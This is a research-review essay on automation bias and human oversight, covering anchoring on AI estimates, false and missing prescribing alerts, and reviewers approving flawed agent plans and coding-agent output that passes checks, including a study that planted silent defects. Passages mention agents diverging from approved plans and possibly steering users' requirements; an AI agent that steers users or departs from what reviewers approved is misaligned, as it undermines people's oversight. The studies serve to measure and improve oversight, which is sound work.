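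A coefficient near 0.5 could therefore be too high, too low or right. Rosbach and colleagues don't report the AI's average error, which is needed to tell, but they do report that its estimate was nearer the truth than the pathologist's in 297 cases and farther in 234. If the AI's and the pathologists' errors were independent and followed bell curves centred on zero, those counts would put the best weight on the AI's estimate near 0.59, and the pathologists would have underused it. But a program that is nearly exact on half of the images and far off on many of the others has larger squared errors than those counts suggest, so the best weight may be well below 0.59. The participants' data are public, so someone could calculate it.

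The effect of the countdown is open to the same doubt. Working alone, the pathologists made errors about 13% larger when they were hurried, so their error variance was about 27% larger. The countdown does not affect the program's accuracy. If 0.41 was the best weight to give the AI's estimate without the countdown, the best weight with it was about 0.47, and the pathologists gave it 0.48. They may have relied on the AI more because their own judgment had become less reliable, which would be statistically sound.

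There is also a problem with the 0.44 itself. Nobody reads the same image identically twice, so a pathologist who ignored the AI altogether would still give a second estimate that differed from the first. Since the AI's figure also carries information about the true percentage, it would help to predict that second estimate, and the regression would credit it with influence it never had. If the true percentages vary widely, the coefficient for someone who ignores the AI comes to:

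part of own error variance that is fresh each time / (own error variance + AI error variance)

If typical errors are 10 points on both sides and half of the pathologist's error variance is new on each reading, the regression would give a coefficient of 50 / 200, or 0.25, even if pathologists ignored the AI. Under those assumptions, a measured coefficient of 0.44 would correspond to a true weight of only about 0.25. The real share of new error is unknown, because Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI. Without such a group, some of the 38 harmful switches may also be ordinary variation. The pathologists probably did use the AI, since their errors fell, but the regression can't show how much.

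Rosbach and colleagues also split the cases by the quality of the advice. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 where its estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first one, and 0.30 where it was farther. They read the 0.30 as a sign that participants could not fully disregard poor suggestions. But pathologists do not know which suggestions are poor, and someone who gave every suggestion the best average weight would also give some to the bad ones. The split also makes participants look better at telling good advice from bad than they were. A second reading made without the AI tends to fall near the truth, and so nearer to whichever of the two earlier estimates was more accurate. On the assumptions used above, a pathologist who never looked at the AI's estimate would show coefficients of about 0.41 and 0.09.

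To show that a pull towards a machine's estimate is anchoring, an experimenter has to measure the errors of the person and the machine on the same cases and show that the person gives the machine more than the best weight. A group that does the task twice without help would show how far estimates drift anyway. Even an excessive weight might come from a false belief about the machine. Someone who thinks its typical error is 5 points, when it is really 20, will give it a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and their only mistake is about its accuracy. Asking participants how accurate they think the machine is would let the experimenter calculate the weight their belief justifies and count only the pull beyond that as anchoring. Mixing in a few estimates that participants know to be random would test for anchoring more directly, since any weight on those is an error, as it was with the wheel of fortune.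 Varying whether the person or the machine goes first can add a further check.

### From a percentage to a plan

A plan has no single scale for measuring how far the machine's suggestion pulls a reviewer. One could count the steps the reviewer keeps, so that changing one step in ten would mean a weight of 0.9 on the machine's plan, but the changed step may matter more than the other nine together. Steps also depend on one another, so a pilot who leaves the computer's route at an early waypoint has to replace most of the legs that follow. The formula for the best weight has no obvious counterpart for plans either, because it requires errors in a common unit, and two flight routes can have different kinds of faults that can't be added together.

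Strack and Mussweiler's experiment gives another reason for caution, because a figure for a building's height had little effect on estimates of its width. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports weaker effects, or none, when the anchor and the estimate concern different dimensions. If a plan proposes a budget of $50,000 and a particular supplier, the reviewer's idea of a reasonable budget may move towards $50,000 without the plan having a similar effect on the choice of supplier. The reviewer may still accept the supplier, but through satisficing or to save effort.

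Anchoring also seems to depend on how people give their answers. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. The usual effect appeared in the two where people typed a number. In a third, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two counts of the letter "b", one of them closer to a hint they had been given. The hint had no significant effect on their choices. In the fourth, participants marked the distance between two cities on a line, and high anchors led to lower estimates than low ones. Approving or rejecting a plan is more like choosing between two answers than typing a number. However, the two-choice experiment was small, and its hints came from the experimenters, so participants had no particular reason to trust them.

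Tversky and Kahneman describe one form of anchoring that does apply to plans. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles to a bet on a single draw from a bag with 50%. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% chance of a single success and don't adjust down far enough. A plan that succeeds only if every step succeeds has the same structure. If it has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working, it succeeds only about 60% of the time, yet a reviewer who checks the steps one by one may be satisfied with all of them. The anchor is the reviewer's own estimate for a single step. The error isn't specific to machines' plans, and people would presumably make it about plans they had written themselves.

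### More time, and considering the opposite

If people stop adjusting too soon when hurried, extra time should weaken the anchor. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, extra time did reduce agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts about students, but later experiments have given the idea little support.

Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either half or twice the true length. The gap between the high-anchored and low-anchored estimates was 1,629 km for people with a limit of about two minutes and 1,507 km for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In another, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions after seeing what they were told was another participant's answer. Those under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average and the rest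 took 9.9, but the anchor shifted both groups' answers about equally. Across the four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Defenders of adjustment can reply that people in a hurry may adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. Röseler and colleagues also suggest that people may move back and forth, so that extra time doesn't carry them steadily away from the anchor. Participants in the four experiments got no reward for accuracy, and two of the experiments produced no pull towards the anchor that extra time could have weakened. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that occupying people's minds with another task made anchoring stronger. Mental effort may therefore affect anchoring even if a few extra seconds don't.

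The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict better than any of these. A person estimating the length of a river can only consult their memory, and more time adds nothing to it. Rastogi's participants could use extra seconds to read more of the ten facts about each student, and the pathologists could zoom in on the image. If they did, the extra time helped them gather information and did not reduce anchoring. An experimenter could check by hiding the ten facts after ten seconds and giving half of the participants another 15 seconds to think. If adjusting away from the anchor takes time, the extra seconds should help even when the facts are hidden.

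The other remedy, considering the opposite, asks people to think of reasons why the proposed answer could be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer proposed it in 2000 in response to selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If so, deliberately recalling facts that don't fit should restore the balance. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller anchoring effects, or none, in experiments with interventions against bias. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what causes anchoring. A contrary fact gives people a reason to change their estimate whatever the cause, so the remedy could work even if selective accessibility is wrong, as the experiments by Harris and colleagues suggest it may be.

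Evidence that considering the opposite works against arbitrary numbers is also weak evidence that it will help with an AI. Any push away from a worthless anchor helps, but a push away from an informative one can do harm. Suppose that considering the opposite halves the weight people put on an AI, from 0.5 to 0.25, and that their own typical error is 10 points. If the AI's typical error is 20 points, their final error falls from 11.2 to 9.0. If the AI is as good as they are, it rises from 7.1 to 7.9. The remedy would be useful if people could find more objections to bad estimates than to good ones, so a test should include both.

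People judging a plan can consider the opposite more concretely, for example by asking what would have to happen for the plan to fail. That question might have helped the pilots who took the computer's eastern route, but it would have done so by making them look at the weather map again, which is a wider search for evidence.

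## Chess players and prescribers: a narrower search for evidence

A search for evidence can go wrong in three ways that look the same in the final decision. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. She may never have opened the drug's reference page. She may have read several pages, but mostly about another drug that the computer had suggested. Or she may have read the warning without taking it in. The first two are forms of narrowed search. The third is not, and getting people to open more pages would not prevent it.

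### A good idea that hides a better one

People narrow their search around their own ideas even when no machine is involved. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out amounts of water with jugs of known sizes. After five problems that one method could solve, he gave them a similar-looking problem that needed a different method. Many said it had no solution, although people who had not done the first five solved it easily.

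Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in strong chess players in 2008. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, describe two of their studies. In one, a familiar solution reduced players to the level of players three standard deviations lower in skill who saw a position with only the best solution. In the other, experts looked for the fastest checkmate in a position that had a familiar one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. They found only the longer one. They said they were still searching for something quicker, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar solution. Other experts, who saw a version of the position without the familiar solution, found the three-move checkmate, so it was not too hard for players of that strength.

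Sheridan and Reingold then ran an experiment with 34 players, 17 of them experts with an average Canadian rating of 2223 and 17 unrated but active club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of four test positions, which the researchers mixed with eight others to hide the purpose. Every test position seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but one or more of Black's pieces prevented it, and the best move was always elsewhere. One position resembled a smothered mate, in which White gives up a rook beside the enemy king, Black's rook captures it and so blocks the king's escape, and a knight then gives checkmate. In the test position, a black bishop guarded the square the knight needed.

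In the first of the four positions, the familiar move was a bishop check that improved White's game but was not the best move. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. The experts never chose it in 51 attempts, and most club players avoided it too.

The players looked at the corner almost at once, after 0.4 seconds on average for experts and 0.7 for club players. Sheridan and Reingold divided each attempt into four equal parts to see how this attention changed. Players who chose the good bishop move, whether experts or not, showed no significant decline in the share of time they spent looking at the corner. The nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, both experts and club players looked away.

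The nine successful experts also returned to the corner more often, in short glances. Their comments afterwards suggest that some of them were working out how the better move would help the pieces there. A researcher who measured only total looking time would have taken these glances as a failure to let go of the familiar idea. Records of where a reviewer looks in a plan need the same caution, because a reviewer may return to a step to test it or because they like it.

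The eye movements don't prove that a fixed gaze caused the worse choice, since a player who already prefers the bishop move will keep looking at it to work out what follows. The earlier experiment by Bilalić and colleagues is better evidence that the familiar idea blocks the answer, because other experts found it once that idea was removed. Satisficing is also a less likely explanation for its result, since the players said they were still searching. Sheridan and Reingold's players were told to be quick as well as accurate, and some may have stopped at a move they liked. Six of the 16 who chose the bishop move had not ruled out that it was checkmate.

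### Mediocre plans and plainly bad ones

If the chess result carries over to plans, people will miss better alternatives more often after seeing a mediocre plan than after seeing a plainly bad one. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives feedback. A player who follows it a move or two ahead sees it fail and has a reason to look elsewhere, but a decent move gives no such reason. The contrast rests on a single position with a good familiar move, which players always saw before the three positions with blunders. The positions may also have differed in other ways that made the better moves easier or harder to see.

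A chess player can also see on the board everything needed to refute a move. The eastern route that several of Layton and colleagues' pilots accepted was bad mainly because it relied too heavily on a forecast, and tracing the route on the map did not reveal this. To a reviewer, such a plan is more like the good bishop move than the failed smothered mate.

The result also does not show that mediocre plans do more harm in total. Nobody blundered in 51 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, that is still consistent with a true blunder rate of up to about 5.7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Experts chose the good but inferior move 47% of the time. If reviewers behaved like these experts and saw equal numbers of mediocre and terrible plans, the terrible ones could still do more harm in total, provided each one accepted did more than about eight times as much harm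 as an accepted mediocre one.

The players' first idea in these experiments came from memory, whereas a reviewer's may come from a machine. The chess studies therefore show that having a plan in mind can narrow a search even when there is no computer to trust or share responsibility with. They don't show how much a plan from someone else would narrow it. Reviewers might let go of a machine's plan more easily because it isn't their own habit, or less easily because they think there are reasons for it that they can't see. A machine's plan might even help by suggesting something that an expert's habits would have hidden.

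### Prescribing with right, wrong and missing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. Each case listed three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe every medicine except those they believed to be errors. A drug reference on the same screens contained the information they needed.

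In a third of the cases, the computer gave a correct alert when the student entered the dangerous medicine. In another third, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the rest, the researchers told students that the alerts were off and advised them to use the reference. They also told all the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against the reference.

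Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong alerts. They withheld the safe medicine in 7.4% of cases without alerts and 64.3% when a false alert flagged it. If both kinds of error count equally, the alerts reduce total errors as long as they are wrong in fewer than about one case in three. Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines significantly changed these effects.

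This computer commented on prescriptions as the student entered them, rather than proposing a treatment, and the student could take the absence of a comment as approval. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI systems that screen prescriptions, describes the same risk for pharmacists, who may read a missing alert as confirmation that the order is correct. Such a system therefore in effect gives a verdict on every prescription, usually by showing no alert.

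A follow-up, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), examined which reference pages the students had opened. It left out the interrupted cases because the interruptions came while students were reading the reference. The table shows the results for the page on the dangerous medicine.

| Alerts | Opened the page | Prescribed the medicine after opening the page | Prescribed the medicine without opening the page |
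|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

With wrong alerts, students opened the page on the dangerous medicine about a third as often as they did with no alerts. They opened the page on the falsely flagged medicine in 48.9% of the cases where the false alert appeared. So the students were still checking, but they checked the medicine the computer had flagged and mostly ignored the dangerous one it had missed. The pilots with an automatic route, by contrast, opened nearly as many displays as those who drew their own.

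The false alert may have caused some of this by itself. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image sometimes miss a second, which researchers call satisfaction of search. A student who thinks the alert has flagged the only mistake in a case has less reason to look for another. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two kinds of error, because every case with a false alert also had a missing alert. Separating them would require a group whose cases had a missing alert but no false one.

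### How much of the harm came from unopened pages

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the extra errors. But they did not assign which students would open a page, so something else may explain part of the link. For example, a student who half remembers that a medicine is dangerous in pregnancy is more likely both to look it up and to avoid it.

Even if the link is wholly causal, unopened pages account for less than half of the harm. In the cases without interruptions, students prescribed the dangerous medicine 47.1% of the time with no alerts and 77.1% of the time with wrong ones, a rise of 30 percentage points. Suppose that the wrong alerts had changed only how often students opened the page, and not how well they did with or without it. The share of cases with this error would then have been:

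0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5% ≈ 54.1%

That is a rise of only 7 points. Alternatively, keeping the error rates from the cases with wrong alerts but restoring the higher rate of opening the page removes 12 of the 30 points. Either way, most of the increase remains.

Much of what remains comes from students who relied on their own knowledge. Without alerts, those who didn't open the page still avoided the dangerous medicine in 42.5% of cases. With wrong alerts, they avoided it in 17.2%. Part of this drop could be because the group now included students who would otherwise have looked the medicine up. But even if all of those additional students had made the mistake, the group would still have avoided the medicine in about 27% of cases. Some students apparently stopped using knowledge they had, which a count of opened pages doesn't measure.

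The students also divided their reading time in a way that had little to do with the alerts. When they used the reference at all, they spent 33.6% of their time on it in cases with three medicines and 19.5% in cases with eight. Given the median time for each kind of case, that is very roughly 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight. Students with more medicines to check seem to have read less about each one, although they didn't make significantly more errors.

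### Looking but not seeing

Some students opened the right page and still made the mistake. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere. Of the students who opened the page on the falsely flagged medicine, 45.9% withheld it anyway, although nothing on the page supported the alert. Of the students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine, coincidentally also 45.9% prescribed it after a wrong alert.

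With no alerts at all, 35.4% of the students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine prescribed it anyway. The difference between 35.4% and 45.9% could easily be due to chance, because the second figure is based on only 37 students' cases. Much of this failure is therefore ordinary misreading or misunderstanding of a drug reference, which would happen without any machine. The false alerts are stronger evidence of the machine's influence, since students rarely withheld the same medicines when no alert appeared. Even so, a student could have read the page properly and withheld the medicine out of caution. The page also showed that the alert was false only by not listing the problem, so a student had to read all of the relevant text to be sure. One student who overrode a false alert explained that the reference listed no such interaction.

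Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such failures by attention. They reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They argue that automation bias and complacency overlap, and that attention is central to both, along with the characteristics of the person, the situation and the machine. On this account, someone who trusts an aid may give less attention to the evidence, either by not looking at it or by thinking about it too little to notice a conflict.

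The prescribing experiment supports part of this account. Lyell and colleagues report that students who prescribed dangerous medicines had put less mental effort into the task than those who avoided them. They found no such difference for students who acted on false alerts, so inattention explains the omission errors better than the commission errors. Competition between tasks doesn't explain the errors well either, since the students had only one task and no time limit. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that their longer cases may not have differed enough from the shorter ones to affect the error rates, because students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine about as often in both.

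### Teachers with the evidence in front of them

If attention or judgment can fail after the search has ended, people should sometimes accept a wrong proposal even when they can see everything they need to judge it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were right. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system.

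In the harsh version, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the suggestion seemed to come from a colleague and 1.58 when it seemed to come from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, to this distance. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The label's effect was therefore modest and appeared only when the suggestion was too severe. Most of the distance from the fair mark was present under both labels.

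This experiment is evidence about judgment rather than search, because the teachers had no page to open or missing fact to find and could work out the fair mark by counting ticks on a list. Some may have skimmed the list, and without eye tracking the experiment could not detect this, but the researchers had removed every obstacle to reading it. The experiment also can't show how much the suggested mark itself changed the teachers' decisions, because no group marked the work without a suggestion. Some teachers may have stayed near 5 because they thought a student with one right answer deserved credit for effort.

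Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result to how the teachers saw the AI's ability and responsibility. They estimate that perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares total more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately. The result for the label is sound, but its cause is still uncertain. The ability figure is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, because in both versions they rated the colleague as more able than the AI, and the harsh mark only narrowed the gap. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have rated the source to suit a decision they had already made.

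### Prompts, training and practice with failures

A prompt to verify helps most directly by getting people to open evidence they would otherwise leave unopened. The prescribing data give a rough idea of the most it could achieve. Suppose a prompt had made every student open the page on the dangerous medicine, and they had then done as well as the students who opened it unprompted after a wrong alert. They would have prescribed the medicine in 45.9% of cases, about the rate with no alerts, instead of 77.1%. If every student had also opened the page on the falsely flagged medicine, the share who withheld it would have fallen only from 64.8% to 45.9%. Both estimates probably overstate the benefit, since a student who opens a page out of curiosity is likely to read it more carefully than one who opens it in response to a prompt.

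Actual prompts have worked less well. Every student in the prescribing experiment was told to check the alerts, but when the alerts were wrong, most still didn't open the page on the dangerous medicine. The experiment can't show whether the instruction helped, because every group received it. But Lyell and colleagues say that attempts to counter automation bias, including prompts to verify, training about the bias and exposure to machine failures, have had little success. A general prompt to check every medicine also has to compete with an alert that names one.

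Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. That is too strong if it means that no instruction can reduce the bias, because *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit from warnings. Its second experiment randomly assigned 198 people to be told or not told about possible AI errors, and to see an AI that made either false positives or false negatives. A warning could help by making people look harder at the evidence, or simply by making them discount the AI.

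Discounting a machine's recommendations also means discounting the correct ones. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru of a short course in AI literacy for students. The course did not significantly reduce their reliance on wrong recommendations, and it led them to ignore correct ones more often. The physicians in Pakistan had much longer training, 20 hours, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the training. General scepticism seems to be easier to teach than the ability to tell which recommendation is wrong.

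Practice with machine failures is meant to build that ability by letting operators see an aid go wrong before they depend on it. The chess blunders suggest why this might work, since players abandoned a familiar move once they saw that it failed. But operators need feedback to learn from failures. The medical students saw wrong alerts in three of their nine cases, but nobody told them afterwards which alerts had been wrong, so a student who trusted a false alert in one case had no reason to distrust the next. Practice would also have to include missed alerts, because operators who have seen only false alarms may learn to doubt alerts while still taking the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

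Lyell and colleagues recommend showing doctors only the relevant information, at the point in their work where they need it. This is fairly easy for a false alert, because the system can show the reference's list of interactions beside the warning. When an alert is missing, there is no warning to put the list beside, so the system would have to show the main dangers of every medicine as the doctor prescribes it. An experiment could show these dangers to half of the students and leave the other half to open the reference pages themselves. If the students who had the warning on the screen still prescribed the dangerous medicine, they would be like the teachers who had the list of right answers, and more searching would not have helped them.

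## Approving an agent's plan: settling for good enough

A reviewer who has read everything about a plan can still make a mistake by never asking whether there is a better one. Simon described satisficing in the 1950s. A person who satisfices considers options one at a time and stops at the first that meets their minimum standard, which Simon called their aspiration level.

### Simon's rule with numbers

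Suppose that the plans a person could think of are worth from 0 to 100 points, spread evenly, and come to mind in random order. The person takes the first plan worth at least 60. Two plans in five meet that standard, so the person considers 2.5 plans on average. The plan they take is equally likely to be worth anything from 60 to 100, so it is worth 80 on average. Now suppose that a machine first shows them a plan worth 62. They judge its worth correctly, apply their usual standard and accept it, which leaves them with a plan worth 18 points less than the average from searching alone.

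How much the person loses depends on the plans the machine usually produces. If its plans were also spread evenly from 0 to 100, the ones that met the standard would be worth 80 on average, and the person would save some work and lose nothing. If its acceptable plans averaged 90, the person would do better than they would alone. Satisficing does harm when the machine's plans cluster just above the person's standard.

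Whether taking the plan worth 62 is even a mistake depends on how hard it is to think of another. If each new plan costs effort worth 8 points, searching alone costs 2.5 × 8 = 20 points on average and leaves 80 − 20 = 60. The machine's plan gives the person 62 for nothing. For a cost of c points per plan, the best standard is:

best standard = 100 − √(200 × c)

This gives a standard of 60 when getting another plan takes away 8 points and 80 when it takes away 2. Simon suggested that people's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, but he didn't think people calculate them this way. If someone can get another plan from an agent with one more request, the best standard is high, but they may keep the standard they had when they wrote plans themselves.

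This assumes that the person can tell what a plan is worth. Someone who thinks a plan worth 40 is worth 62 will also stop searching, but their mistake is in judging the plan, and a higher standard may not correct it. A record of which plans people approved can't show whether they set their standard too low or misjudged the plan.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out by calling simulated services such as a bank or an airline. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and the other half could not. Within each half, some participants supervised the execution, approving or correcting each action, while the rest let it run, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

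Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted an answer as matching a plan's quality if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The table gives the range across the four groups, except in the editing column, which covers only the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Trust matched plan quality | Rating as written | Average rating after editing | Executed correctly |
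|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 11–21% | 3 | 2.9 | 66–78% |
| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 3–10% | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | None | 80–97% | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 75–95% |
| Book flights | None | 82–90% | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 90–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 75–85% | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 3–23% |

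Participants trusted most of the plans, whether or not they were correct. Their trust therefore matched plan quality in 75 to 97% of judgments on the correct plans but only 3 to 27% on the flawed ones. The published figures for the 127 people who couldn't edit imply that they trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and the same share of the correct ones. Across all participants and tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.056.

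Editing didn't help much. It improved the currency plan but worsened the repair plan and lowered the ratings of all three correct plans. Part of the drop for the correct plans comes from the scale, since a plan with the top rating can only lose points. But 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan, so most of them were not simply accepting the plans as they were. They changed some plans that needed no changes and left most of the serious faults in place. A satisficer would have left the good plans alone, so this pattern looks more like an inability to tell which plans needed work. Satisficing better fits the comment of one participant, who had mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

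The faults were hard to see. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan listed both transactions under a single main step, but the agent could perform only one action for each main step. It bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked complete to someone who had forgotten it.

He and colleagues' scoring also counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. They asked participants whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, and the flawed credit card plan did so in 66 to 78% of cases. Participants who trusted it were usually right about the outcome but were scored as wrong. For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and few of the trips came out right. Supervising the execution raised the success rate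 for that task from 3–6% to 22–23%, though most supervisors still let the wrong itinerary through.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than those behind agents in 2026. Current agents would probably not make some of these mistakes, such as losing a transaction because of how the steps are numbered. The experiment therefore can't show how often people now approve bad plans, but it may still show how they respond to a tidy, detailed plan that contains a fault.

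### A spreadsheet plan that most users left alone

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that used a better model and gave people more ways to change the plan. It tested a plan mode for an agent that builds Excel workbooks and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature. In plan mode the agent first asks the user questions, then lists up to seven steps of one sentence each. The user can add, delete, reorder or rewrite the steps, or run only the first few. Each of 24 people did one task in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. The tasks were to make a budget, make a schedule, choose a holiday or choose a film.

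Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its steps directly, though 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps. The finished workbooks were similar in both modes. After using plan mode, 22 people said they were satisfied with their workbook, compared with 23 after working without it.

Simon's rule predicts this when the first plan is good enough, but the same thing would happen if the plan was simply good. Participants had answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, mostly before they saw a plan, so the plan already contained much of what they wanted. They could also correct the workbook afterwards, so they lost little by accepting an imperfect plan. Because the tasks had no right answers, nobody can count the faults that participants missed.

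The agent's questions did not lead people to ask for more, though in principle they could have raised people's standards. In plan mode, 44% of the requirements that people expressed were answers to these questions, but people expressed about as many new requirements with plan mode as without it, 6.5 on average compared with 6.4. The questions prompted people to state earlier the requirements they would otherwise have added after seeing the workbook. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may also have steered people towards the features it treated as important.

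### When the checks pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people overlook faults in a coding agent's work by planting some. Each of the 36 participants completed six Python programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants were approving finished code rather than a plan, but they too had to decide whether to accept work that looked complete.

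Participants rarely stopped at the first sign that the code was good enough. In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects and usable results (92%), they looked further after the check passed, for example by running the code on examples or asking the agent about it. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). The table shows how far they got in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
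|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The six participants in the first row fit Simon's rule well. The 14 tasks in the last three rows fit it badly, because people went on to test particular risks but then looked in the wrong place, misread what they found or failed to repair it. The 23 general checks may or may not fit the rule, since someone who reruns the supplied example may have decided that a second pass is enough, or may not know what else to try.

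In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but a defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then have been zero. Participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at this task but in only 8% of attempts at the hardest task.

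Participants' confidence also counts against the idea that they knowingly settled. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone who knowingly accepted an incomplete check should have been less sure. Participants spent less time on the defects they missed than on those they fixed, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8. But the times for fixed defects include the repair, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped.

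More experienced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that much of the problem was a lack of skill, unless skilled programmers also hold themselves to a higher standard.

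Other results suggest that reviewers' standards can change. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The share of tasks in which people looked beyond the check stayed at about 92%, but they tested more relevant risks and recognised more of what they found. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits Simon's account if one visible failure raises the standard and one success lowers it again. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the experiment was too short to show how reviewers' habits change over months.

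### What developers say they do

Interviews are better evidence that some people settle on purpose. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. Dhanorkar and colleagues connect these habits to Simon's idea of satisficing and see them as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read.

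The developers adjusted their standards to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Accepting a lower standard where a fault would do little harm is sensible satisficing.

Checking a plan is riskier than checking the work, because an agent can depart from a sound plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts that started from a top-rated plan, about one in three, still produced a wrong result. A current agent would probably do better.

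Another developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line instead of stopping early, and the lines "looked legit", but he seems to have lacked the knowledge to judge them. The interviews can't show how often either pattern leads to a mistake, since nobody checked the developers' work for faults they had missed.

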